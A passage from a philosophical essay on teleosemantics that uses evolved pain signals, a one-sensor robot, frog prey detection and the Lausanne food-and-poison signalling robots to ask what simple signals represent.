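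The rule checks the pain unit, but this may only be shorthand for checking the injury. Both checks give the same scores as long as the unit copies the injury exactly, and Acerbi and Parisi clearly meant the penalty to stand for slower healing. But then their intention connects the penalty with injury, which is the point of the borrowed-meaning objection.

### Letting the signal evolve

The second simulation adds a gene, with a value between 0 and 1, that sets how much random noise the body adds to the pain signal. At 0, the pain unit tracks injury perfectly. At high values, the unit gives the network almost no information about whether the body is injured. Acerbi and Parisi started every organism with a value between 0.9 and 1.0. The gene has a 1% chance of mutating to a new random value between 0 and 1.

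After about 200 generations, the average noise value had dropped below 0.1. By the end, the organisms scored about as well as those in the first simulation, though they took somewhat longer because two things had to evolve. With 100 offspring in each generation, about one organism per generation would get a new noise value, so about 200 new values would have appeared in 200 generations, about 20 of them below 0.1. A single mutation could turn a useless signal into a clear one, without gradual improvement.

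In the second simulation, the producer's performance also affects which organisms reproduce. This matters most on Neander's theory, where a signal's content depends on what selection favoured the producer for responding to. On her view, the signal in the first simulation has no evolved content, because the producer was never under selection. In the second, selection favoured bodies whose signals responded to injury.

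This assumes, however, that the organisms lost points for moving while injured. Acerbi and Parisi do not restate the penalty for the second simulation, and the original wording would have odd results once the pain unit's state no longer has to match the injury. If the two-point penalty for moving applied only while the pain unit was on, the network would always have the information it needed, since the pain unit is one of its inputs. Yet they attribute the low early scores to the organisms not knowing when to rest. That explanation makes sense only if the penalty depended on the injury itself.

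The fall in noise does not show whether the penalty depended on the signal or on injury, because in either case noise that kept switching the pain unit on in healthy organisms would reduce their feeding time. A better test would add a gene that could disconnect the unit. Organisms without pain would take over if the penalty depended on the signal, and would die out if it depended on injury.

Even if the penalty did depend on injury, evolution could only adjust how clearly the signal tracked injury. No value of the gene that controls this would make the signal track hunger or the distance to food. Acerbi and Parisi write that the body must determine which of its states to signal, but they made that choice themselves when they connected the pain unit to injury.

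Maass, Janzen and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Afferent Architectures*, left more of this to evolution. They simulated a bricklayer's knee over a working lifetime and evolved 64 damage-sensing channels for it. Each channel receives the same readings of stress, strain and shear. Evolution sets how much weight a channel gives to each reading, the weighted total at which it responds, and how long the response lasts. The channels' outputs combine into one signal between 0 and 1, and a separate program learns by trial and reward how hard the bricklayer should work.

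This learning program loses reward both for damage and for a high signal, so it learns partly to keep the signal down, much as in Acerbi and Parisi's first simulation. The rule that decides which channels evolve scores the bricklayer's performance after learning and subtracts the accumulated damage, but it does not count the signal. The bricklayer would idle if its channels responded to harmless loads, and its knee would wear out if they missed harmful ones. Damage therefore helps explain why the evolved channels respond as they do. In tests, bricklayers with evolved channels also scored higher on the task than those with hand-designed channels, averaging 0.166 against 0.012, although results varied widely.

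### When moving is worth the risk

Suppose an organism in the second simulation loses two points when it moves while injured. Simple arithmetic, which is not in Acerbi and Parisi's paper, then gives the value of the signal. Let *f* be the average amount of food a moving organism finds per step, and let *p* be the probability that it is injured, given the current state of the pain unit. Moving gains *f* − 2*p* on average and resting gains nothing, so moving is better than resting only if *p* is less than *f*/2.

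Their graph of scores allows a rough estimate of *f*. It includes a comparison population that was never injured, whose score was simply the food it ate, and the scale ends at 50 points. Over a life of 500 steps, even the best of these foragers therefore found at most about 0.1 pieces of food per step. At that rate, the average points per step are:

| | Healthy | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Move | +0.1 | −1.9 |
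| Rest | 0 | 0 |

Moving then pays only if the chance of injury is below about 5%.

Acerbi and Parisi give the probability of an injury as 0.01% per step, but this must be a slip, and the actual chance was higher. At 0.01%, only about one organism in twenty would ever be injured, and injuries would take up about 0.2% of all steps, yet they report that the organisms were in pain on roughly 15% of steps. A probability of 0.01, or 1%, roughly fits that figure. Healthy spells would then last 100 steps on average, with 20 steps of injury between them, so an organism would spend about one step in six injured.

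An organism that is injured 15% of the time and has no information about its body should never move. It would gain 50 points from food and lose 150 in penalties if it moved on every step, whereas it would score zero if it always rested. With a perfect signal, it could forage only on the 85% of steps when it is healthy and score about 42.

An organism that should rest whenever it lacks information should also rest when its pain unit is active, so activity in the unit does not change what it should do. When the unit is silent, the chance of injury falls from 15% to below 5%, and the organism should forage instead. In this simulated world, the pain unit therefore works more as a signal that foraging is safe than as an alarm.

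An organism can benefit from a pain signal that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the pain unit has the wrong value 10% of the time, in healthy and injured organisms alike. Out of 1,000 steps, the unit is off on 765 healthy steps and 15 injured ones. The chance of injury when the unit is off is therefore about 2%, so the organism should move, and it would score about 24 over its life. If the unit were wrong 23% of the time, foraging would only break even. The network has no memory, so it cannot filter out errors by comparing several steps. A poor forager also needs a more accurate signal than a good one. An organism that found only 0.02 pieces of food per step should move only if the chance of injury was below 1%.

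If the pain unit gives a false alarm by activating in a healthy organism, the organism loses one step's foraging, worth about 0.1 points. If the unit misses an injury and the organism moves, the organism loses about 19 times as much. As with Papineau's eagle calls, frequent false alarms would not change what the signal means.

On Millikan's theory, the pain unit's silence has content too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she treats every signal as one of a set, with a rule that matches each member to a state of the world. The pain unit has two possible signals at any moment. Activity matches an injured body at that moment, and silence matches a healthy one. A miss, in which the unit is silent while the body is injured, is therefore a false signal, not just the absence of a true one.

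In *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, Maass (2026) argues that a harm signal is worth having only when the individual can't predict the threat, loses little by avoiding it and loses a lot by ignoring it. ("Nociception" is the detection of harmful stimuli.) In Acerbi and Parisi's simulation, injuries strike at random, and an organism loses a twentieth as much by resting for a step as by moving while injured. At the misprinted rate, however, the signal would hardly matter, because an organism that ignored its injuries would score about 48 and one with a perfect signal just under 50.

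Maass also finds that a harm signal can be of little use without memory. He simulated floor-layers whose knees hurt only during the work that wears them down. Workers who felt this pain but forgot it by the next day kept going back to the harmful work and gained about one year of working life, compared with 4.4 years for workers who remembered it. Acerbi and Parisi's organisms can manage without memory because their pain unit stays on throughout an injury, whatever they are doing.

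### A sender and a receiver in one body

The second simulation resembles the philosopher David Lewis's model of communication. In his 1969 book *Convention*, Lewis described pairs of behaviours, one for making a sign and one for interpreting it (Planer and Godfrey-Smith 2020, *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*). One of his examples was Paul Revere's lantern code, in which one lantern meant an attack by land and two meant an attack by sea. In the simulated organism, the body is the sender and the network is the receiver.

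A clear pain signal and a tendency to stop in response to it are useful only together. Acerbi and Parisi do not report how the two first arose, but the response could have arisen by chance. The initial weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so many networks in the first generation would have moved less when the pain unit was on. A mutation that made the signal less noisy could have helped one of these networks immediately.

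The sender (the body) and the receiver (the network) also have the same interests, because the genes for both belong to one organism and depend on one score. A misleading signal would therefore bring no advantage. Interests can diverge when the receiver is another animal. In *Pain expressiveness and altruistic behavior*, Williams, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) simulated agents that could express pain and help one another, and found that these behaviours were evolutionarily viable only under some conditions.

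On a historical theory, the pain signal meant nothing in the first generation, because no earlier signal had helped any organism. It came to mean injury gradually, not in any single generation, as clearer signals spread. They spread because organisms that had them rested when injured and fed when healthy.

*Propositional content in signalling systems* implies that the signal would have had its meaning from the start. It begins with the philosopher Brian Skyrms's theory that a signal's content depends on the information it carries, which makes false signals hard to explain. It proposes that content depends instead on the information the signal *would* carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which each state of the world has its own signal. In the second simulation, that outcome is activity for injury and silence for health, so even the first generation's noisy signals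 would mean injury, though they would often be false. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao also think that information alone cannot account for false signals, but they use function to explain them. A teleosemanticist will side with them, because the equilibrium account bases the meaning of early signals on a success that only later generations will achieve.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) accepts that a biological function needs no interpreter, but argues that teleosemantics explains only which content a state has in a system that already uses content, not how such a system first arises. On this view, theorists who appeal to a selected mechanism whose output has the right use have already assumed what they needed to explain.

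The simulation answers part of this complaint. No organism in the first generation had a usable signal, and selection produced one with only food, penalties and copying, none of which presupposes content. But Acerbi and Parisi had connected the body to the pain unit, and the pain unit to the network, before evolution began. They showed how a producer and a consumer can come to work together, but not how either comes to exist. A simulation that started without a pain unit and let mutations add new inputs would address the complaint more directly.

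### Whether simulated damage is damage

Injuries to the organisms in Acerbi and Parisi's simulation did not damage the computer. Searle remarked in 1980 that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn the neighbourhood down, and a simulated injury seems equally harmless. If there was never any damage, it is hard to see how a signal could have evolved to represent it.

The selection in Acerbi and Parisi's simulations, at least, was real. A computer made more copies of some lists of weights than of others because of what those weights had done, and a selected function requires nothing more. Pennock (2007), in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence*, asks how a simulation of something differs from another instance of it, and draws his examples from digital evolution, in which computer programs evolve. TeachEngineering's *Introduction to Digital Evolution Handout Answers* describes Avida,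 a well-known system of this kind, as "an instance of evolution in a modeled environment", and that description also fits Acerbi and Parisi's simulations.

The computer stores a simulated organism's injury as a number in its memory, and this number is as real as the heat under a floor. If the penalty for moving at the wrong time depended on this number, the injury lowered the scores of organisms that moved then. A teleosemanticist can therefore say that the pain signal represents the injury and is sometimes false.

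It is less clear whether the condition counts as *damage*. Suppose somebody renamed it "hawk overhead". The hawk would appear at random, stay for 20 steps and take two points from any organism that moved. The program would run as before and the same networks would evolve, but people would call the pain unit a hawk detector. Nothing in the simulation places the condition in the organism's body rather than in the sky above it. The experimenters supplied the description "damage", even if evolution explains why the signal is connected with a time when an organism loses points by moving.

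A simulated injury would be harder to redescribe as a hawk if it affected the organism's body. For example, it could halve the organism's speed until the organism had rested for 20 steps, with no penalty in the scoring rule. An organism that kept moving would stay slow and find less food. In Maass's model, which is somewhat similar, wear reduces what the simulated knee can do, and a career ends when the worker can no longer do enough of the remaining work to keep the job. Simulated wear is thus a loss of abilities that the worker needs, which is close to what damage is for an animal. This does not require anyone to feel pain, and Acerbi and Parisi leave open whether simulations can explain why pain is felt.

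The one-sensor robot doesn't depend on a programmer to make its damage matter, because ruined wheels don't turn.

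## The frog's fly and the robot's dark floor: what exactly the signal represents

A frog will snap at a passing fly, and also at a lead pellet or a scrap of cardboard moved in the right way. Philosophers disagree about whether the brain state that triggers the snap represents a fly, food, or something small, dark and moving. The frog is mistaken about the pellet if the state represents a fly, but correct if it represents something small, dark and moving, even though the pellet doesn't feed it. The one-sensor robot raises the same question, since its harm signal means *dark floor* on Neander's theory and *hot floor* on Millikan's.

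### What frogs and toads snap at

In a classic 1959 paper quoted in NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes*, Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues observed that a frog chooses its food only by size and movement. It will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, but it will leap at any small object that moves like an insect or a worm.

To find out what makes toads hunt, the zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert moved black shapes past them against a white background. A stripe set off hunting when it moved lengthwise, as a worm does, but not when it was turned at right angles to its direction of travel. Toads were more attracted to small squares that moved in steps, ideally one or two a second, than to squares that glided. *Neuroethology of releasing mechanisms* (2010) describes the hunt as a sequence in which the toad turns towards the prey, approaches it, fixes its eyes on it and snaps.

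Neander relies on experiments of this kind, which show that the animal's visual system responds to shape and movement. Nothing suggests that it can respond to nutritional value. As with the robot's floor sensor, she concludes that the state represents only what the system can respond to, something like *small, dark and moving*. A frog that snaps at a pellet is therefore not mistaken. Her theory still allows for error. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and its brain state is false because a hand isn't small.

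On Millikan's theory, the state represents *frog food*, because snapping fed earlier frogs only when there was food where they snapped. She accepts that frogs cannot see nutritional value, but denies that a state must represent what causes it. If it had to, she argues, a tortoise could not think that there was food ahead. Neander's answer comes from vision science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard theories of vision hold that the brain represents an object's visible surface before its invisible properties. If the frog's visual state means only *food*, the frog has skipped the first step.

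### Properties that always occur together

Jerry Fodor argued that teleosemantics gives us no way to choose between these answers. Suppose that in the frog's pond all flies are small, dark, moving things, and nothing else is small, dark and moving. A frog then eats the same things and leaves as many young whether it snaps at flies or at small, dark, moving things, so we can describe its detector's function either way. But if the content depends on which description we choose, it comes from us, which is what teleosemanticists wanted to avoid.

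The usual reply is that the distinction between the heart's pumping and its thumping applies here too, because two properties can always occur together even if only one affects survival.

Fodor then turned to properties that occur together in every environment. Every figure with three sides has three angles and, he assumes, a law of nature ensures that every creature with a heart has a kidney. People can think about one property in each pair without thinking about the other, and Fodor doubted that any history of selection could distinguish them. His opponents answer that hearts and kidneys have different effects, so selection could favour a detector that responded to one and not the other. If having three sides and having three angles have exactly the same effects, they may be a single property that people think about in two ways.

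The appeal to causes answers Fodor, but it doesn't settle what the frog represents, because both of the properties in the frog's case were causes. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a gene in antelopes. The gene changes the shape of haemoglobin, so the blood takes up more oxygen. The antelopes can then live on higher ground, where they find richer pasture, stay healthier and leave more young. Every step helped the gene spread, so any of them could be called its function. Likewise, ancestral frogs' detectors responded to small, dark, moving things and so got the frogs fed. Neither effect is a by-product like the heart's thump. The same problem would arise even if half the dark specks in the pond had been grit rather than food.

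### A hundred dark patches

Suppose that 95 of every 100 dark patches in the robots' arena are hot. Each robot starts with a full battery, and its score is the distance it covers before the battery runs out. Reversing off a hot patch saves 10 units of energy, because heat warps the wheels and makes them harder to turn. Reversing off a cool patch wastes 1 unit.

Over 100 dark patches, a robot that always reverses is 95 × 10 − 5 × 1 = 945 units better off than one that never does. A robot that could detect heat directly would be 950 units better off. The five false alarms lose the robot only 5 units, so selection would barely favour robots that could avoid them. Reversing on every dark patch would be worthwhile as long as more than one in eleven was hot.

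The harm signal could represent at least five different things. The table shows whether the signal would be true or false under each interpretation in four situations: when the robot is over a cool dark patch, over a cool pale floor with oil on its sensor, over a hot dark patch with heat-proof wheels, and over a hot dark patch with a battery so nearly flat that damage can no longer affect the score.

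| Content | Theory | Cool dark patch | Oil on sensor | Heat-proof wheels | Flat battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark floor | Neander; Dretske's strict standard | true | false | true | true |
| Hot floor | Millikan; Papineau | false | false | true | true |
| Staying here will cause damage | arguably also fits Millikan's procedure | false | false | false | true |
| Staying here will lower the score | arguably also fits Millikan's procedure | false | false | false | false |
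| Reverse now | Millikan, as a second content | neither | neither | neither | neither |

Reading the signal as *dark floor* predicts that the robot will reverse on all 100 dark patches and never on a hot pale one. Reading it as *hot floor* explains what reversing achieves, and so why it saves energy 95 times and wastes it five times. If we assign content in order to explain success and failure, as Shea suggests, *hot floor* is better. An engineer who needs to know what the robot will do next should prefer *dark floor*.

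The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a story to show that Millikan gives too little weight to predicting behaviour. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy this state, and every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red of the sunrise. At dawn, predators called snorf hunt in the valley, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents that there are fewer snorf in that direction, not that something is red. But if somebody plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly walk over to it. Pietroski adds that today's kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one.

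Millikan accepts the consequence. Carolyn Price defends her, arguing that content should make sense of behaviour, and that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. This defence is weak, because people do climb hills to see things, such as the sunrise.

The one-sensor robot resembles the kimu, but it has no pleasures or reasons to argue about. If somebody painted the hot patches white, the robot would drive onto them. So Pietroski's test works on the robot, but it only shows what switches the signal on, and Millikan already agrees that darkness does that.

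### Running evolution again

An experimenter who evolves robots can log every controller, every patch each robot crossed and every unit of energy it gained or lost, then repeat the evolution with one thing changed. Nobody can rerun the evolution of frogs with the flies and the dark specks separated.

This would resolve some cases of the kind Fodor described. Suppose the heaters also produce a magnetic field, which might disturb the robots' circuits. Heat and magnetism always occur together in the arena, so the scores alone cannot show which made reversing worthwhile. The experimenter could warm the patches with hot-water pipes in one rerun and put cold magnets under them in another, repeating each several times because mutations are random. If the link between signal and motor evolved only in the runs with pipes, heat did the harm, and nobody would have reason to say that the signal represented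 a magnetic field.

Darkness and heat are harder to separate in this way. The results of three reruns are easy to predict:

- With the heaters off, reversing would waste 100 units over 100 dark patches, so controllers with the link would die out.
- With the heaters moved to random places under the pale floor, reversing on dark patches would again waste 100 units. The link would die out and the robots would go on burning their wheels, since they have no sensor for heat.
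- With white patches over the heaters and dark floor everywhere else, the robots would evolve a link from *bright* light to reverse gear.

Neander and Millikan would both predict all of this. Neander would say that the signal in the arena with white patches means *pale floor*, while Millikan would say that it still means *hot floor*. The experiment cannot show who is right, because they agree about every cause and disagree only about which one determines the signal's content.

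Further reruns could show how heat is related to damage. Dark patches would no longer cause damage if the robots had heat-proof wheels, but they would again if they were cold and covered in broken glass. On a historical theory, these results wouldn't make the original signal about damage, because reruns aren't part of the original robots' history and cannot change what their signals meant. They are only evidence of what caused what in the original run, where heat did the damage every time.

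Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, tell a story about a similar gap between knowing a system's history and knowing what it represents. A bank's neural network gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550, too low for a mortgage. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. It explains that programmers trained the network on millions of old cases to match human assessors' scores, and that with other training data the same program might have learned to evaluate people's political affiliation. Lucie now knows how the network is wired and how it was trained, but she still needs a theory of which of these facts give the number its meaning.

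A teleosemanticist can always hope that knowing more about the frog's evolutionary past would settle what its signal represents. The robot's past is completely logged, so there is no missing history to appeal to. If the content of the robot's signal is still unsettled once all the facts are known, then either the theory needs another condition or there is nothing more to find out.

Some teleosemanticists accept that there may be no further fact about what a signal represents. According to the encyclopedia, Papineau thinks that content is indeterminate in creatures whose minds don't have separate beliefs and desires, and Dennett regards such indeterminacy as harmless. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, agrees that it is often unclear what selection favoured something for, but argues that the unclarity is local and that most content is determinate within fairly narrow limits.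 The robot gives her some support, because even if her procedure leaves open whether the signal represents heat, damage or a lower score, the signal is false on the five cool patches in all three cases.

### Two ways to narrow the content

Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, argues that Millikan's theory leaves content indeterminate, although Millikan says it doesn't. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, agrees and distinguishes two sources of the problem. *Horizontal* indeterminacy is about which stage leading up to a signal the signal represents, such as the dark floor, the dim light that reaches the sensor or the weak current in the circuit. *Vertical* indeterminacy is about which property of the same thing the signal represents, such as whether it represents a patch as hot, as damaging to wheels or as lowering scores.

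Artiga thinks Millikan can solve the horizontal problem. Given that the robot's signal is on, a weak current in the sensor does not help make reversing useful, so the current is not part of the signal's content. But heat, damage and the loss of energy all help explain why reversing was useful, and Millikan's procedure gives no clear way to choose among them.

Nicholas Agar proposes including all the candidate contents, so that the frog represents *small, dark, moving food*. By the same method, the robot would represent *dark, hot, damaging, costly floor*. Artiga objects that a theory should assign contents that are both definite and recognizable to scientists. Neander made the point by imagining a theory on which every mental state represents that today is Tuesday, which would be a terrible theory even though its contents would be perfectly definite.

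Martínez asks what keeps the candidate properties together. Mosquitoes are small, winged and nutritious because of how their bodies develop. Philosophers call a group of properties held together by some process a *homeostatic property cluster*, and some use such clusters to define biological kinds. To find a signal's content, Martínez first lists the properties that the signal has the function of indicating, then looks for the process that keeps them together. The content is the smallest cluster maintained by that process that includes every property on the list. For an imaginary dragonfly that eats only mosquitoes, this is roughly *mosquito*. Martínez specifies the smallest cluster because a larger one might include the whole planet, if the earth regulates itself as the Gaia hypothesis claims.

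The one-sensor robot is an awkward case for this proposal. Physics explains why hot patches damage wheels, but hot patches are dark only because an experimenter painted them. If the heaters had scorched the floor, a physical process would connect all the properties, and the content might be something like *scorched patch*. Artiga objects more generally that because Martínez doesn't start from the consumer, he can't exclude patterns of light from the list, so the final cluster may be a jumble. Artiga's second objection is that a creature can presumably represent redness, which may not be a cluster at all. Martínez must therefore either claim that everything we can represent is a cluster or find another theory for the exceptions.

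Artiga's solution combines Millikan's starting point with Martínez's question. He lists the properties that the simplest explanation of the consumer's past successes must mention. The signal's content is the property on the list that best explains why the others were present. One way to find it is to count how many of the others each property explains.

For the robot, the list contains heat, damage and loss of energy. Heat explains the damage and the loss of energy, damage explains only the loss of energy, and the loss of energy explains neither of the others. The signal therefore means *hot floor*. The method gives an equally natural result for bees that collect water to cool their nest. What they collect is liquid, evaporates and cools because it is H₂O, so the bees represent water.

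Real dragonflies eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects, so no single property explains all the others. Artiga accepts that their brain state therefore means *mosquito or aphid or leafhopper*, and so on, for which *bug* is a fair approximation. If 50 of the robot's dark patches were hot and 45 had a corrosive coating, the signal would mean *hot or corrosive floor*.

The result depends heavily on what goes on the list. If the list included the working heater, which explains why the floor was hot, the signal would mean *working heater below*. Artiga would presumably exclude the heater, because reversing on hot floor helped no matter what had heated the floor. But a dragonfly that caught something nutritious was likewise fed, no matter what kind of animal it caught. If the simplest explanation leaves out the heater, it is unclear why it must include mosquitoes.

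Artiga's proposal also gives Neander little reason to give up *dark floor*, because it assumes that the consumer's needs determine content. He argues that toads snap at cardboard because they falsely represent it as a fly. This explains why the snap is a mistake, but it doesn't explain, as Neander's list of visible features does, why toads snap at moving cardboard and not at motionless food.

### Signals that describe and direct

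Millikan thinks simple signals represent both how things are and what to do, so on her view the robot's signal can mean both *hot floor* and *reverse now*. She calls such signals *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end. For example, the call a hen makes when she finds food means both that there is food at that place and that her chicks should come and eat it.

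The call's descriptive content is the condition that must hold for the chicks' response to succeed. Its directive content is the effect that the call has the function of producing in them. Similarly, the robot's signal describes the floor as hot and directs the robot to reverse.

The signal can therefore go wrong in two ways. On a cool dark patch, the description is false but the robot still carries out the instruction. On a hot patch, the description is true, but a cracked solder joint could stop the signal from reaching the motor, so the robot doesn't carry out the instruction. The idea is also related to the theory that pains are commands.

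Millikan does not think that all representations are like this. Beliefs can simply describe and desires can simply direct, and she and other teleosemanticists suggest that both developed from simpler states that did both jobs. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that her theory makes this development impossible:

1. A representation is a state that connects a producer with a consumer, both of which have selected functions.
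2. The consumer has the function of producing some effect, and it normally succeeds only under some condition.
3. The representation describes that condition.
4. The representation also has the function of getting the consumer to produce the effect, so on the pushmi-pullyu view it directs the consumer to do so.
5. Every representation therefore both describes and directs.

The conclusion follows from what a representation is, so it would hold for every possible mind. No state could lose one kind of content and keep the other. Artiga leaves open whether to change the basic theory or to drop the claim that simple signals have both descriptive and directive content.

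The most natural reply is that a belief has no particular effect. Someone who believes an umbrella is in the hall cupboard might fetch it, leave it there or conclude that a friend has returned it. Papineau and Millikan both suggest that a state stops directing when it no longer leads to specific behaviour. Artiga answers with the example of beavers, which slap the water with their tails when danger is near. Suppose some beavers responded by hiding, others by running away, and others by attacking the predator or guarding the burrow. The splash would still mean *danger*, because all these responses helped only when there was danger. But a theorist can work out that meaning only by starting from the set of responses that the splash has the function of producing. So, according to Artiga, the splash still directs the beavers to produce one of them.

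This answer is weakest where it moves from a set of responses to an instruction. An instruction to do any of a hundred things hardly directs anyone, and Artiga allows that the directive content of such states may be much less definite. A teleosemanticist could accept this weaker conclusion and say that a belief directs a person to act in whatever way makes sense if the belief is true. But this would not explain how a state could direct without describing, as a desire seems to. On Millikan's theory, if a state has the function of producing a response, it also describes the condition that the response needs to succeed.

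Another reply is that only basic representations have both descriptive and directive content. Artiga responds that teleosemanticists then need an objective difference between basic representations and the rest that explains why their content differs. Such a difference is hard to find because Millikan sees no sharp break between them. She even counts chemical messengers in the body as representations, much as zero counts as a number. Complexity alone does not separate the two groups, since she thinks that even a sentence as complex as "we don't eat peas with our fingers", said to a child, both describes and directs.

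The one-sensor robot's signal has only one effect, so its descriptive and directive contents are both specific. Suppose the robot had an extra circuit that made it reverse, swerve or speed across, depending on how far onto a patch it had gone. On Millikan's account, the signal would still describe the floor as hot, because all three responses save energy only on hot floor. But it would direct the robot only to get off the patch, and the extra circuit would determine how.

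## Robots that evolved to signal food and poison to one another

The part of the one-sensor robot that makes the harm signal and the part that acts on it belong to the same robot, so neither could gain by misleading the other. Separate robots can be rivals. If a robot gets more food when others go the wrong way, selection may favour lights that mislead them, and some philosophers doubt that a signal between rivals means anything. A group in Lausanne evolved robots that could see one another's lights, and varied how much each robot could gain by helping the others.

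### An arena with food and poison

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) placed ten simulated robots at random in a square arena three metres wide, with a food source near one corner and a poison source near the opposite one. Both sources shone red, and robots could see them from anywhere in the arena. To tell which was which, a robot had to drive onto the paper disc under a source. Its floor sensors could distinguish the grey disc at the food from the black one at the poison. A robot gained a point for every 50 milliseconds at the food and lost one for every 50 milliseconds at the poison.

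Each robot also had a camera with a 360-degree view and a ring around its body that could light up blue, which carried no penalty. A simple neural network linked the camera and floor sensors to the robot's two tracks and its light, and evolution could change the strength of each link. The strengths started out random, so the first robots had no tendency to look for food or to light up in any particular place.

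Only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away. A robot that lit up near the food would help others find it but might lose its own place.

The experimenters evolved populations of 100 colonies for 500 generations. In some populations the ten robots in a colony were clones, and in others they were unrelated. The computer bred each new generation either from the best 20% of individual robots or from all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. The experimenters evolved 20 populations for each of the four combinations, and another 20 in which the blue lights did not work.

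### One light, two codes

Among clones bred from the best colonies, 12 of the 20 populations evolved to light up near the food, and robots in all 12 approached blue light. In the other eight populations, robots lit up near the poison, and in seven of these they avoided blue light. The food-signalling populations scored an average of 259.6, compared with 197.0 for the poison-signalling ones. Floreano and colleagues suggest that signalling food works better because a robot can keep signalling for as long as it eats, and because its blue light stays visible when the crowd hides the red light.

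Both codes also evolved among clones bred as individuals and among unrelated robots bred by colony. In all three cases, robots with lights scored 7% to 17% higher than robots without them, according to Mitri's doctoral thesis from the project, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009). Unrelated robots bred as individuals scored 4.7% lower with lights than without.

Lewis's account of lantern codes led to the *sender-receiver model*, which philosophers and biologists use to analyse cases like this. The world is in one of several states. The sender observes the state and produces a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and acts on it. How well they do depends on whether the action suits the state. Artiga uses this model to state teleosemantics in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, with the producer as the sender and the consumer as the receiver.

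The robots had two ways of sending and two ways of receiving:

| | Receivers approach blue | Receivers avoid blue |
|---|---|---|
| Senders light up at the food | More robots find food | Robots keep away from food |
| Senders light up at the poison | Robots gather at the poison | Robots keep away from poison |

Two of the four combinations work, and a population changing from the poison code to the better food code would have to pass through one that doesn't. Among clones bred by colony, no population changed code in the last 200 generations. In the other two cooperative treatments, the poison code was weaker because robots at the poison lit up only about a fifth of the time. Four populations in those treatments switched to the food code, presumably because they lost less by giving up the weaker code.

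### What the light means when robots cooperate

In Millikan's procedure, the consumer is the set of links that steer a robot when it sees blue. In the food-signalling populations, steering towards blue raised scores when the light was at food, so the light means *food here*. A robot that lights up over bare floor gives a false signal. In the seven populations that avoided blue, the light means *poison here*. In the remaining population, robots lit up at the poison but the others did not keep away. No consumer there benefited from the light as a warning, so on Millikan's theory it was not one, even though an observer could have used it to find the poison.

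"Food" here is just a grey disc that adds to the score. The experimenters chose the name, as Acerbi and Parisi chose "damage". But the blue light avoids the main problem with Acerbi and Parisi's pain unit. The scoring rule does not include blue light, so the light does not represent its own occurrence, and it can be false.

These populations are also the best evidence so far against the claim that a robot's signals get their meaning from its makers. The same makers gave all 20 populations of clones bred by colony the same bodies and scoring rule, with the same aims. The light still came to mean food in 12 populations and poison in seven, so the makers' intentions cannot explain the difference.

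An objector could answer that the team intended the light to mean whatever the robots came to use it for. The team did want communication, and they supplied the lamp and camera that made it possible. That explains why there was a signal at all, but such an open intention leaves the history of selection to determine what the light means.

### How much a poison light tells a robot

Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how far the signal changes the probability of a state:

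information about a state = log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)]

P(state) is the probability of the state without the signal, and P(state | signal) is its probability given the signal. A signal carries one bit about a state if it doubles the state's probability, zero bits if it leaves the probability unchanged, and minus one bit if it halves the probability.

Here the state is that a particular robot is at the poison. Floreano and colleagues report that in poison-signalling populations of clones bred by colony, robots at the poison lit up 82.3% of the time. Two more numbers have to be assumed. The first is the probability that a robot is at the poison. If robots are spread evenly over the arena, this is 2.4%, the share of the floor that counts as poison in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009). The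 second is how often robots anywhere else light up, which is assumed to be 5% of the time.

A robot's light is then on with probability 0.024 × 0.823 + 0.976 × 0.05, or about 0.069. The part of this that comes from the poison is about 0.020, so the probability that a lit robot is at the poison is 0.020/0.069, or 29%. This is 12 times the original 2.4%, and log₂ 12 is about 3.6 bits. The same assumptions give these results for the three cooperative treatments:

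| Robots | Lit when at the poison | Chance that a lit robot is at the poison | Information about poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, bred by colony | 82.3% | 29% | 3.6 bits |
| Unrelated, bred by colony | 24.0% | 11% | 2.1 bits |
| Clones, bred as individuals | 18.3% | 8% | 1.8 bits |

The results depend heavily on the assumption that robots away from the poison lit up 5% of the time. If they lit up 20% of the time, the first figure would fall from 3.6 bits to 1.9.

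Even in the best case, seven in ten lit robots would not be at the poison. Their lights carry the same 3.6 bits as those of robots at the poison, and Skyrms's formula gives no basis for calling them mistakes. On Millikan's theory, they are false alarms and do not change what the light means, just as false eagle calls do not change what the vervets' call means.

### Hiding the food

Unrelated robots bred as individuals evolved to emit blue light mostly when they were far from the food. Oddly, robots in 17 of the 20 populations still approached blue light.

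Mitri and colleagues traced this to the first generations. They made one set of robots light up at random, half the time, wherever they were. As these robots became better at finding food and staying near it, they crowded there, so there was more blue light near the food than elsewhere. From about the ninth generation, robots approached blue light. Biologists call this kind of information a *cue*, because the robots had not evolved to provide it.

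In a second set of experiments, the robots' use of their lights could evolve too. The light gave the most information about the food's direction in generation 16. By then, a robot that lit up while eating was attracting competitors, and selection began to favour robots that stayed dark at the food. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to light up at the food than at the poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up at the food.

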